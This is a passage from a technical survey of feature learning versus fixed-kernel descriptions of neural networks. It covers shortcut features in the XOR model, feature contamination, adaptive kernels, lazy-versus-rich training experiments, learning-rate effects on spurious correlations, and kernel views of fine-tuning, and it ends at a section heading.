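A fixed kernel needs far more data. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied a rotated version of the task and considered every predictor that is a weighted sum of tangent-kernel similarities to the training examples. They proved that with up to d² examples, with high probability, all such predictors misclassify at least a constant share of new inputs, even at infinite width. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019) gives a matching upper bound, so the requirement is d² up to log factors.

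The d² comes from the eigenvalue of XOR. As a product of two inputs, XOR is one of d(d − 1)/2 eigenmodes of degree 2, or 4,950 for d = 100, each with an eigenvalue η of at most order 1/d². A kernel learner has learned half of it once the number of examples P reaches κ/η, which is therefore at least of order d². Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved a sharp version for ridge regression in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. When P is well above d and well below d², the learner's output is roughly the part of the target that is linear in the inputs, which is zero for XOR. The number of random features imposes the same kind of limit, and whichever is smaller, that number or P, limits what the model can learn.

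The trained network avoids this cost because it can turn its hidden units towards the two inputs that matter. Four units are enough, since

−x₁x₂ = ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|),

and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The question is how SGD finds these directions. Early in training the outputs are close to zero, and every example pulls on the weights with the same strength. A hidden unit with output weight a then receives an average push proportional to a times the average of y·x, where y is the label and inputs that leave the unit switched off count as zero. For the weight on x₁, the relevant product is y·x₁ = −x₂. It averages to zero over all inputs, but not over the inputs that switch the unit on, provided that the unit already has some weight on x₂. The weight on x₁ therefore grows in proportion to the weight on x₂, and vice versa. Units with a positive output weight grow exponentially along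 x₁ − x₂, and units with a negative one along x₁ + x₂.

Glasgow calls this the signal-finding phase. In the next phase, the units that have found the signal also gain larger output weights, which makes them grow even faster. It is therefore enough for a small fraction of units to find the signal.

### Adding a shortcut to XOR

Exponential growth from a small random start is slow at first, which gives a simpler feature time to become dominant. Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar analyse this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They keep the XOR label but make a third input, x₃, agree with it on all examples except a minority group, which makes up a share q of the data (λ in the paper). The network and training method are essentially Glasgow's, with fresh examples at every step.

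The push on the weight for x₃ depends on y·x₃, which averages 1 − 2q. A unit is on for about half of the inputs, so the push is about a(½ − q). This push does not require the unit to have useful weights already, whereas the push on the signal does. If the initial weight vector has length r, its component in any given direction is about r/√d. Each step therefore adds on the order of r times the learning rate to the shortcut weight, and roughly √d times less to the signal.

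Training goes through three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, the shortcut weight of every unit takes on the sign of that unit's output weight. In about half of the units it starts with the wrong sign and has to cross zero.
- The shortcut weight then grows geometrically for a number of steps of order log log d divided by the learning rate. By the end it dominates all the other weights, and the sign of the network's output is x₃ on nearly every input. The signal has been growing at a similar rate, from a much smaller start.
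- In the last phase, which takes up most of the training, growth of the shortcut slows down and growth of the signal almost stops.

The last phase is the interesting one. By then the margin, meaning the label times the output, is about +γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, where γ is roughly the average squared shortcut weight. Under logistic loss, an example with margin γ pulls on the weights with strength 1/(1 + exp(γ)). The shortcut weight w₃ therefore changes in proportion to

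w₃·[(1 − q)/(1 + exp(γ)) − q/(1 + exp(−γ))].

The first term is the majority's contribution, which increases γ but shrinks as γ grows. The second is the minority's contribution, which decreases γ. They cancel at γ = log((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 for q = 0.1. A logistic regression on x₃ alone would converge to the same value.

The large margins also shrink the gradient for learning the signal, as in the kernel account by Pezeshki and colleagues. A second effect arises in the hidden units, where the signal grows only if x₁ and x₂ affect whether a unit is on. When the shortcut weight is much larger than the others, x₃ alone determines that. LaBonte and Muthukumar bound the signal's growth by two terms that shrink exponentially in the squared shortcut weight.

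Their theorem states that majority accuracy then tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0 as d grows. With a suitable initial scale, this happens even with enough examples, up to log factors, to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires q to shrink faster than 1/log d. By the end of the training period it covers, γ is about log log d, so the pull of each majority example has fallen to about 1/log d. If q were larger than this, the minority would already have reversed the shortcut's growth.

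The minority examples are a small share of the data, but there are many of them. The theorem uses batches of much more than d·log⁶d examples, so with q = 1/log²d, every batch contains more than d exceptions to the shortcut. A single husky in snow was enough to correct the two-weight regression, but that model was trained until it fitted every example, whereas the shortcut dominates this network's learning throughout its training period.

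### When the exceptions keep a constant share

The evidence for a constant q is preliminary. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated networks with ten hidden units and d = 100. With a large enough minority share, the shortcut weights grew past their balance point and then shrank, and several units learned the signal at around step 500. The units then formed two sets, one for the signal and one for the shortcut. Units with a large signal weight had a small shortcut weight, as we would expect if a dominant shortcut weight stops a unit from learning the signal. In runs with a larger minority share, the network eventually classified both the majority and minority groups perfectly, but it never fully lost the shortcut.

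They also solved a simplified model of a single unit in which the shortcut has reached its balance point and the signal is still small. The signal then grows at the rate 2q(1 − q)·log((1 − q)/q). If it starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of time for q = 0.1, 59 for q = 0.01 and 404 for q = 0.001. One unit of time is 1/(learning rate) training steps. When exceptions are rare, a network might eventually recover but still fail at the point where its developers stop training.

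This affects two popular remedies. *Just Train Twice* trains a first model briefly, then gives extra weight to the examples it misclassified. These are the minority examples only if the first model has trained long enough for the shortcut to dominate, which takes at least as long as the early phases. *Deep Feature Reweighting* retrains only the last layer, so it works only if the hidden layer contains the signal. The separate groups of units in the constant-share simulations support that assumption, but under the conditions of the theorem, the hidden layer contains very little signal.

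The analysis covers one signal and one shortcut, inputs of ±1, and two layers. Real data usually contain several features of each kind.

### What a fixed kernel would have predicted

A kernel analysis correctly predicts much of this. The shortcut is linear and has an eigenvalue of order 1/d, while XOR has one of order 1/d², so a kernel learner trained on between d and d² examples also outputs x₃. Its accuracy is then near 1 on the majority and near 0 on the minority, for any constant q below ½.

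We can estimate when it recovers. On these data, x₃ correlates with −x₁x₂ with coefficient 1 − 2q, and neither correlates with any other product of inputs, so the ridge formulas apply to the pair on its own. Let P₀ = κ/η be the number of examples at which the learner would have learned half of XOR without the shortcut. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is large enough for its penalty to be negligible, the learner classifies minority examples correctly once

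P > P₀·(1 − 2q)/(4q(1 − q)).

The factor multiplying P₀ is 2.2 for q = 0.1 and 25 for q = 0.01, so rare exceptions delay the kernel learner as well.

| Task | Kernel ridge regression | Two-layer ReLU network under SGD |
|---|---|---|
| XOR alone | Learns it with about d² examples | Learns it with about d examples, up to log factors (proved) |
| Shortcut, with a vanishing share of exceptions | Uses the shortcut until P is well above d² | Uses the shortcut at the number of examples that suffices for XOR alone (proved) |
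| Shortcut, with a constant share of exceptions | Uses the shortcut until P is of order d² | Can recover XOR later in training (simulated) |

The theorem alone is therefore not an example of a failure that only feature learning could explain. However, a fixed kernel does not capture how the network comes to fail. It has no hidden units that turn towards the signal or that x₃ can lock into one state, so it cannot predict the separate groups of units or the dependence on the initial scale. The kernel account also wrongly attributes the failure to having too few examples to pick out one product among thousands, whereas the network fails even with enough examples to have learned XOR on its own.

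The simulations do not show whether the network still needs less data than a kernel when a shortcut is present. Each batch had 5,000 examples, so two batches contained d² = 10,000, and by step 500 the network had seen 2.5 million. A kernel fit to that much data would probably have learned XOR too. But the kernel formulas describe a finished fit, while the simulated networks were still training. For gradient descent in the kernel regime, *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) reports that XOR takes about d² steps as well as d² examples.

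### Background features that predict nothing

In all the examples so far, the network relied on something that helped it during training. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proved that a network can also fail because of features that are uncorrelated with the label.

Each input in the data is a sum of core features and background features, all pointing in different directions. The core features are multiplied by the label. The background features have positive strengths that are independent of the label and become negative in the shifted test data. The core features alone determine the label, both before and after the shift. A two-layer ReLU network trained by SGD, with fixed output weights and a small weight decay, reaches near-zero error on the training distribution but not on the shifted one.

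The cause is that hidden units come to respond to one class only. A two-input example shows why this matters. Let the core feature c be +1 or −1 according to the label, and let the background b always be +1 in training. A unit that is on only for the positive class sees only the input (1, 1), so every update pushes its weights in that direction, background included. A unit for the negative class grows along (−1, 1) in the same way. With σ the ReLU, the network becomes

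f = ½[σ(c + b) − σ(−c + b)].

The model correctly outputs +1 and −1 on the two training inputs. If the background b changes to −1, the output is zero for both classes. At b = −0.5, the output has the right sign but is only a quarter as large as on the training inputs.

A linear unit is active on every input, so training examples from the positive class add the background to its weights, those from the negative class subtract it, and the two cancel. Zhang and colleagues proved that the background weights of a linear network stay close to zero in their setting. Weight decay does not prevent the problem in the ReLU network, and the example suggests a reason. A unit with weights (½, ½) gives the same output on (1, 1) as a unit with weights (1, 0), but its weight vector is shorter, so weight decay favours it.

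The proven contrast is between ReLU networks and linear networks. It does not carry over to random-feature models or tangent kernels, because these are nonlinear in their inputs. We can calculate the random-feature case directly in the two-input example. With infinitely many random ReLU features, the minimum-norm fit keeps 0.47 of its output when the background flips, whereas the linear model keeps all of it and the trained units keep none. Part of the drop in output therefore comes from the nonlinearity and the rest from training the hidden layer, but two inputs are too few to show how the drop divides in general.

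The measure C from the earlier regressions does not detect this failure either. C is the covariance between the original label and the network's output after the core part of the input is replaced. The background carries no information about the label, so C is zero however strongly the network responds to the background. Balancing majority and minority groups would also not help, because there are no such groups.

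### Copying a robust model

Zhang and colleagues first experimented on real images, using six pretrained image encoders that cope well with distribution shift, such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. For each encoder, they trained a new network of the same architecture, from random weights, to reproduce the encoder's internal representations. They then fitted a linear classifier on each network's representations and compared the new network with the original encoder on eight datasets with distribution shifts.

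The copies did about as well as the originals on the training distribution. On shifted versions of ImageNet, after adjusting for accuracy on the training distribution, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard networks and the pretrained ones. They did even worse on wildlife-camera photographs and on a dataset that mixes photographs with drawings and other styles.

Spurious correlations do not easily explain this, because any in the original's representations should have harmed both models about equally. But explanations other than feature contamination remain possible. A copy that matches the original on its training images can still differ from it on others, and any inductive bias could determine how. More specific evidence comes from inside the networks. After training, most hidden units of the copies were nearly inactive for most classes and strongly active for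 a few. The theory requires this asymmetry, which weakened on shifted images. When the researchers padded small photographs with red pixels unrelated to the label, the features of a trained residual network took on visible colour.

In principle, the remedy is to restrict the updates to the directions of the core features, but the designer has to know which features those are, as with the attention mask for missing votes. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on diverse data helps in a different way, by making the network represent background features linearly without removing them. They offer preliminary experiments in support, but no proof.

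### Kernels that adapt to the task

These proofs follow individual weights through training, which is hard to extend to deeper networks or real data. Another approach keeps the kernel but lets it change. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed an algorithm of this kind, the recursive feature machine. Its kernel is

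K(x, x′) = exp(−c·√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))),

where c is a constant and the matrix M sets how much each input direction counts towards the distance between two examples. The algorithm starts with M equal to the identity and fits an ordinary kernel regression f. It then replaces M with the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training examples, where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input. Directions in which the prediction changes quickly now count for more. The algorithm fits f again with the new kernel, and repeats.

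The wolf example shows what repetition can do to a spurious feature. To keep the algebra short, use a linear kernel and only the diagonal of M. The first fit gives snow a share of s²/(1 + s²) of the output, as before. The new M multiplies each feature's strength by the weight it has just received, and the second fit gives snow a share of s⁴/(1 + s⁴), the third s⁸/(1 + s⁸), and so on. At s = 1.1 the shares are 0.55, 0.59, 0.68, 0.82 and 0.95. The adaptive kernel moves from the kernel regime's answer to that of the rich limit, where the stronger feature gets everything. (With the full matrix M, a linear kernel would stay at its first answer, because the gradient has only one direction.)

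Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that deep networks do something similar. For a layer with weight matrix W, the matrix WᵀW measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input. They propose that WᵀW is proportional to the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, where the gradient is taken with respect to the layer's input. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85 in fully connected networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular datasets. They proved the relation only for restricted cases, such as a first layer that starts at zero and takes a single gradient step, or layers trained one at a time.

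They used it to look for spurious features. One network learned to tell trucks from planes in 1,000 photographs with a small star in the corner, gold for trucks and black for planes, and both matrices showed that it relied on the star alone. Another network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy, and the matrices indicated that it relied on the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22. The diagnosis is useful because nobody had planted this shortcut.

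Recursive feature machines showed the same preference for simple features. In a task with 500 planes, 53 trucks and a star that identified the class, the first fit used a fixed kernel and had a test accuracy of 55.8%. After several rounds of updating the feature matrix M, the machine had learned to use the star and its accuracy was 100%. The test images also had the star, so learning it counted as better generalisation. If the test set had swapped the stars between classes, the same change in M would presumably have made the predictions worse. An adaptive kernel can therefore reproduce a network's reliance on a shortcut that a fixed kernel barely uses.

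Takakura and Suzuki (2024) derived an adaptive kernel directly from a network in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*. They assumed that the output layer adjusts much faster than the hidden layer, so the output weights always solve a kernel regression and training the hidden layer amounts to choosing the kernel. Although this choice affects the output weights nonlinearly, they proved that the problem is convex and that noisy gradient descent converges to its best solution. Their bound on the convergence time can be exponential in the inverse of the penalty strength. For a target that depends on a single direction of the input, the kernel's alignment with the target rises during training from order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, to a constant.

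High alignment between the kernel and the labels reduces the number of examples needed to perform well on the training distribution. It is a weaker guide to performance on other inputs, because alignment is an average over the training distribution. If every wolf in the training images stands in snow and no other animal does, a kernel built on the snow is exactly as well aligned with the labels as one built on the animal.

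## Experiments that switch feature learning on and off

Nobody has proved comparable results for a full-size image classifier trained on photographs. But an experimenter can train such a classifier twice, once with feature learning and once with almost none, and compare the mistakes.

### The design and its confounds

A large output multiplier α makes a network lazy, so changing α can switch feature learning on or off. George and colleagues trained two copies of an image network from the same initial weights and on the same images, one at α = 1 and the other at α = 100. Both copies start with the same tangent kernel, but only the α = 1 copy changes it much during training.

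Changing α also changes how long training takes. On CIFAR-10 the ordinary copy trained for 200 passes through the data, while the lazy copy needed 1,000 to converge. Comparing them after equal numbers of passes would mostly show that the lazy copy was behind, so George and colleagues compared them at equal training loss. At equal average loss, a copy ahead on some training examples must be behind on others. The design can therefore show which examples each regime learns first, but not that one regime learns everything better.

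Some confounds remain. By the time the losses match, the lazy copy has taken many more steps, each about a hundred times shorter in weight space. It may also finish with lower accuracy on ordinary test images, which alone might explain a poor score on shifted images. Most of the networks also lack batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch. George and colleagues left it out because a large α would magnify every small fluctuation in those statistics.

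### How far ordinary training moves the kernel

If ordinary training hardly changed the tangent kernel, the two copies would behave alike, and with small training sets they roughly do. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained networks and their linearised versions to tell the groups apart. With few images, the two had similar accuracy, and the networks fitted the data with weights close to their initial values. With more images, the weights moved further, and some of the networks became much more accurate than their linearised versions.

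As the weights change, the kernel becomes more aligned with the labels. In these experiments, its alignment with the function the network was learning grew far more than its alignment with any other function, and the rest of its spectrum kept roughly the same relative order.

The rotation speeds up fitting, but it doesn't always help on new images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues labelled images by the 400th eigenmode of the initial kernel and trained three models: a network, its linearisation at the initial weights, and a linear model that used the trained network's kernel. The third model fitted the training labels much faster than the second, but its test accuracy was much lower, about as low as the network's. On the task with two groups of classes, the rotated kernel raised test accuracy for some networks. A network that learns features quickly fits whatever pattern matches its training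 labels, and whether this improves test accuracy depends on the pattern.

Learning curves are another way to measure how much a network differs from its initial kernel. In many settings test loss falls roughly as a power of the number of examples, and *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) compares the exponent for a network with the exponent for its own tangent kernel. The exponent matters more than the loss at any one dataset size. If a network's loss fell as n^−0.5 and its kernel's as n^−0.25, and their losses were equal at 1,000 examples, the kernel's loss would be about three times the network's at 100,000 examples, and the ratio would keep growing with more data.

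Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, plotted such curves and found that the gap depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10, a wide image network and its tangent kernel had similar curves up to about 10,000 images. On staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous one by a new input, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's after about 1,000 examples.

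They also report a null result that should make us cautious about measuring feature learning by how much the kernel changes. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with shuffled labels, which leave nothing to generalise from. The measured change in the kernel did not distinguish the two runs. For a fully connected network on staircase functions, the kernel did change more with the true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error largely unchanged.

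The learning rate also affects the kernel. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, so the error grows once h exceeds 2/η. When the learning rate is fixed, the largest curvature tends to rise to that threshold and then oscillate around it. With squared error, the largest curvature follows the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that at equal training loss, larger learning rates left the kernel better aligned with the labels, in both fully connected networks and vision transformers. Most of the gain came in short bursts when the curvature was falling. In one run, the alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step during these bursts, but between them it changed by only 0.0003 per step or fell.

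Jiang and colleagues connect this to generalisation through a known bound on test error, which is lower when the labels lie mostly in the kernel's leading eigenmodes. Their networks' test loss also improved after the oscillations. But the bound and the test loss both concern only data from the training distribution.

### Easy examples first

George and colleagues wanted to know which training examples benefit when the kernel is free to change. Their first measure of difficulty was a published consistency score, which estimates how often a model classifies an image correctly after training on a sample of the other images. They sorted the CIFAR-10 training images into ten groups by this score and tracked the loss in each group. Both copies learned the easy, high-scoring images first, but at equal average loss the ordinary copy had lower loss on the easy images and higher loss on the hard ones.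 A second architecture gave the same result.

George and colleagues tested another kind of difficult example by giving 15% of the training images a random wrong label and recording the loss on these separately. At first both copies learned only the correctly labelled images, and their loss on the mislabelled ones rose. The lazy copy started to memorise the wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images had fallen to about 1.5, and the ordinary copy when its loss had fallen to about 1.25. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so the ordinary copy had reduced its loss from that level by about 30% more than the lazy copy before memorisation began. The ordinary copy also had a lower best test loss.

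A small solvable model shows where the difference comes from. The model is linear in its inputs, but the coefficient of each eigenmode is half the square of a trained weight. Under gradient descent a coefficient c approaches its final value c* at the rate

dc/dt = 2μc(c* − c),

where μ is the strength of the mode in the inputs. In the lazy version, the factor c in front keeps its initial value c₀:

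dc/dt = 2μc₀(c* − c).

In the ordinary version, a mode that has already grown learns faster than one that has barely started, which hardly learns at all. Suppose two modes have the same final value and one is twice as strong in the inputs. When the stronger mode reaches 90% of its final value, the weaker one has reached 68% in the lazy version. It has reached only 3% in the ordinary version, if both modes start at a ten-thousandth of their final value.

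The order of learning can differ as well. How fast a lazy model learns a mode depends only on the inputs, whereas in the ordinary version it also depends on c*, and so on how strongly the mode correlates with the labels. George and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the two versions learn the examples in opposite orders. So although Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the same tasks were hard for networks and kernels, the theory does not guarantee this for other tasks.

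### The same preference with wrong labels and with shortcuts

The preference for easy examples protects a network from wrong labels but also exposes it to shortcuts. In the solvable model, George and colleagues give every training example a strong shared input and a private input that no other example has. The shared input agrees with the label on most examples and contradicts it on a fraction q. The model first learns the mode formed by the shared input. It then outputs 1 − 2q (0.7 for q = 15%) in the direction that the shared input indicates, even on the examples where that input contradicts the label.

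The loss does not distinguish exceptions that are errors in the data from exceptions that are its most informative examples. If the exceptions are mislabelled images, the shared input indicates their true class, so a prediction that follows it is correct even though it contradicts the recorded label. Following the shared input is a mistake if that input is snow and the exceptions are huskies in snow, because the recorded labels are then correct. In this shortcut case, George and colleagues also add a core input that agrees with every label, but the model still fits the majority first when the core input is weak.

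They looked for the effect in two sets of photographs. An 18-layer network learned to detect blond hair from 20,000 CelebA pictures, in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men were blond. A network of the same design, pretrained on ImageNet and with its batch-normalisation statistics frozen, learned to separate waterbirds from landbirds using 4,795 pictures from Waterbirds. For each dataset, they trained copies at α = 0.5, 1 and 100 and tested them on balanced sets with 180 images for each combination of label and spurious feature.

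Early in training, the lazy copy had the highest accuracy on the balanced test images of both datasets. When the copies were equally accurate on images where the shortcut works, the lazy copy was also more accurate on images where the shortcut fails. Later the three copies' accuracies converged, though on Waterbirds the two non-lazy copies ended slightly ahead. Runs with other initial weights and batch orders gave similar curves.

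The lasting difference was therefore small, and we could call either regime more robust by choosing when to stop training. The solvable model is consistent with this, because both of its versions reach the same final fit and differ only during training. In the Waterbirds experiment, the lazy copy kept the features of a pretrained network, which may already have represented birds well, so the result is only weak evidence about random features.

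### Learning what "same" means

In the shortcut experiments, an easy wrong rule competed with a harder right one. Feature learning has a clearer advantage when the right rule is simple but the initial features express it badly. Tong and Pehlevan (2025) studied such a case in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*. A two-layer ReLU network receives two symbols, each a vector of d random numbers, and has to decide whether they are identical. Training uses only L different symbols, and every test pair consists of new ones. A network that fit the training pairs by memorising which symbols belong together would fail on the test.

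There is a solution that does not depend on the symbols. Choose any direction u and compute

|u·(z + z′)| − ρ·|u·(z − z′)|

for symbols z and z′. If the two are identical, the second term vanishes and the result is positive. If they are unrelated, u·(z + z′) and u·(z − z′) have the same distribution, so a large ρ usually makes the result negative. For ρ = 10 it does so 94% of the time with a single direction u. A hidden unit that computes part of the first term has the same weights for both symbols, while one for the second term has opposite weights.

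Tong and Pehlevan found these two kinds of unit in networks trained in the rich regime. They approximated the training dynamics and estimated that accuracy on new symbols is 91% after training on three symbols and 97% after training on five, whatever the dimension d. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations closely matched the estimates.

In the lazy regime, the hidden weights cannot take on this arrangement. An infinitely wide lazy network can still learn the task because identical and unrelated pairs differ in simple statistics. For example, the sum of all the entries in a pair has twice the variance when the symbols are identical. Tong and Pehlevan proved that the lazy network's test error is at most of order exp(−L/d²), so a number of symbols proportional to d² is enough. This upper bound doesn't prove that the lazy network needs that many, but in their simulations lazy networks needed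 far more symbols than rich ones and got worse as d grew, in line with the d² scaling. The same d² scaling separates kernels from trained networks on XOR, probably for a related reason, since whether two vectors match depends on products of their entries.

The advantage mostly carried over to images. With pairs of random bit patterns, and with pairs of shapes made from five squares, richer networks learned from fewer examples and performed better on larger images. In the third test, networks judged whether two photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, belonged to the same class. The classes used at test time were new to the networks. Richer networks tended to do better there too, except that the richest did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that it overfitted the limited number of photographs.

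*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports a similar contrast on XOR. The inputs lie on a continuous surface, training leaves out one region of it, and the size of the initial weights determines whether a network is rich or lazy. Only the rich networks gave the right answers in the missing region. They had learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs, while the lazy networks kept random high-dimensional features.

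A bias towards simple rules can explain both these successes and the failures in the tests with missing votes. In those tests, networks that learned their features got many unseen inputs wrong because they learned a simpler rule that also fitted the training data. In the equality task, the simplest rule for a rich network seems to be the right one.

### Too much feature learning

α = 1 is not the rich extreme, and several groups have trained networks that learn features more strongly than usual. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10 over a wide range of output scales and tested them under two kinds of shift. On corrupted versions of the test images, accuracy rose as training became richer, just as it did on clean images.

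For the other test, they kept the trained network fixed and fitted a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these new classes rose as training left the lazy regime, then dropped drastically at the richest settings. Accuracy on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images at those settings did not indicate this drop. In the 11-layer network, the representations of images within each new class had spread out relative to the distances between classes, which made the classes harder to separate.

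The linear classifier learns from labelled examples of the new classes, so this is not misgeneralisation in the usual sense. It still matters for Deep Feature Reweighting, a remedy that retrains only the last layer, because a network that has adapted very strongly to its training labels may no longer represent the core feature in a usable form.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds a related drawback when the training data change over time. Networks that learned features more strongly forgot more of what they had learned from earlier data. Features hardly moved at any scale setting below a threshold, and above it their movement increased sharply.

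Even ordinary test accuracy can fall. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained standard image networks to at least 99% training accuracy over a grid of output multipliers and learning rates. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, the best test accuracy across learning rates was 53.57% at the usual output scale and 59.76% with the output divided by 16. Dividing the output by much more lowered accuracy again. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate setting in every architecture they tried.

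They explain the decline with a two-layer ReLU network. When the initial weights are very small, the hidden units turn towards the average of the training examples in their class before the loss has fallen much, and they largely keep that direction afterwards. With limited data, this average differs from the direction that separates the classes, and a network that aligns with it too closely inherits the error. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment. Their theory assumes clean, well-separated classes, and all their test images come from the training distribution, but a shortcut could enter in the same way. If most wolves stand in snow, the average wolf photograph contains snow, and hidden units that align strongly with the average would align partly with the snow.

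Comparing only two values of α can therefore mislead. If the best value lies between them, or beyond α = 1, the experimenter may conclude that feature learning helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on which two were chosen.

### Large learning rates and shortcuts

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, changed only the learning rate. They used datasets in which the core feature always predicts the label and an easier spurious feature usually does. In one dataset, a bright digit appears next to the dimmer digit that determines the label. In another, a handwritten digit accompanies a CIFAR-10 photograph. The spurious feature disagreed with the label in 2.5% or 10% of the training images, depending on the dataset. They trained most of the networks to 100% training accuracy and tested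 them on data without the spurious correlation.

Larger learning rates gave higher accuracy on these tests across the datasets and architectures, until training began to fail. The networks' hidden units also responded more to the core feature, and maps of which pixels influenced the output showed that the output did too. The same trend held for a vision transformer on the CelebA group it classified worst. None of the other settings tested, including batch size, weight penalties and a loss that emphasises hard examples, was as consistently good for robustness and for compressing the network at the same time.

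Their explanation concerns confident mistakes. Early in training, at any learning rate, the network relies on the spurious feature, so it is right on the majority and wrong on the exceptions. A large learning rate then makes the outputs grow quickly, and under cross-entropy loss this shifts the gradient from the majority to the exceptions. For two classes, if the network predicts from the spurious feature with margin m, the exceptions' share of the total pull on the output is qeᵐ/(qeᵐ + 1 − q), where q is their share of the data:

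| Margin m | Exceptions' share of the pull, q = 10% | Exceptions' share of the pull, q = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 16% |
| 5 | 94% | 79% |

When the shortcut's margin is 5, the network trains almost as if the data contained only exceptions. With small steps, the margin may never get that high. In the model of *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, it settles at 2.2 for q = 10%. A large step could carry the margin well past 2.2, and the gradients from the exceptions would then be large enough to break up the units that encode the shortcut.

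Across their datasets, Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because a large learning rate also changes many other things. They did not, for example, test whether directly raising the weight of the exceptions at a small learning rate gave the same benefit.

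### Do the two findings conflict?

George and colleagues found that feature learning makes a network rely more on shortcuts, at least early in training. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates reduce this reliance, although we might expect them to increase it, because Jiang and colleagues showed that they also bring the tangent kernel closer to the labels.

The two groups measured at different points in training, which is part of the answer. George and colleagues saw the difference in the first phase of training, and it had mostly disappeared by the end. Barsbey and colleagues tested networks that had fitted every training example, but their explanation begins with a phase in which the network depends on the shortcut. Feature learning may make a network adopt a shortcut sooner, and large steps may help it abandon the shortcut later.

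With the learning rate divided by α², changing α mainly affects how much the kernel can move, whereas raising the learning rate at fixed α makes the outputs move further at each step. George and colleagues tested this difference on the images with wrong labels by training at α = 1 with learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.000001. At equal loss on the clean images, all the runs followed nearly the same path, at least in the first part of training, but changing α had separated the paths. Even the smallest learning rate did not make training as lazy as α = 100 did. However, they tried no learning rate above 0.01, and one of the comparisons by Barsbey and colleagues was between 0.001 and 0.1. If the benefit of a large learning rate comes from steps that overshoot, runs at 0.01 and below might never show it.

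The tasks also differ. On CelebA, Barsbey and colleagues used gender as the label and hair colour as the spurious feature, while George and colleagues did the reverse, so even the experiments on the same photographs are not directly comparable.

A direct test would vary α and the learning rate together on data with a known shortcut. Yeom and colleagues varied both, but used only ordinary test images. The result would matter for how far kernel models can explain shortcuts, because the argument about confident mistakes doesn't require the features to change. A lazy network with cross-entropy loss also gives more weight to its confident errors. If large learning rates reduced its reliance on the shortcut as much as they do in an ordinary network, a theory of gradient descent on fixed features could account for the benefit. If they did not, the explanation would have to include how the network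 builds or destroys its features.

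## Kernel descriptions of pretrained and fine-tuned models

Most of those experiments started from random weights, but developers usually start from a network already trained on a large and varied dataset. They then fine-tune it by training it briefly on a smaller, more specific dataset. The best reply to the objection that kernels cannot learn features is that pretraining has already produced the features. If a short fine-tune barely changes them, a kernel built from them could describe what fine-tuning does.

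### Fine-tuning as a small correction

Write f₀ for the pretrained network and K for the tangent kernel computed from its gradients. If K stays fixed during fine-tuning, the ridge formula gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ(λI + K)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀(X) lists the pretrained network's outputs on the fine-tuning examples. The network keeps its old output and adds a correction for its errors y − f₀(X). How much of the correction reaches another input depends on that input's similarity to the fine-tuning examples.

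Small errors also make K more likely to stay fixed, because the weights don't need to move as far. A good starting point therefore has much the same effect as a large output multiplier α.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) turns this argument into a theorem about very wide networks. If the pretrained network's error signal on the new task vanishes as the width grows, then during fine-tuning the output follows its first-order expansion and the gradients stay about the same as they were before fine-tuning.

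A prompt can bring a task closer to this condition. To classify film reviews, for example, the experimenter adds "It was" and a blank to each review, then compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" filling the blank. A language model pretrained to fill in blanks can already do this fairly well. Without a prompt, the experimenter has to add a new classifier on top of the network, and the classifier's initial errors do not vanish as the network gets wider.

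### When the pretrained kernel matches fine-tuning

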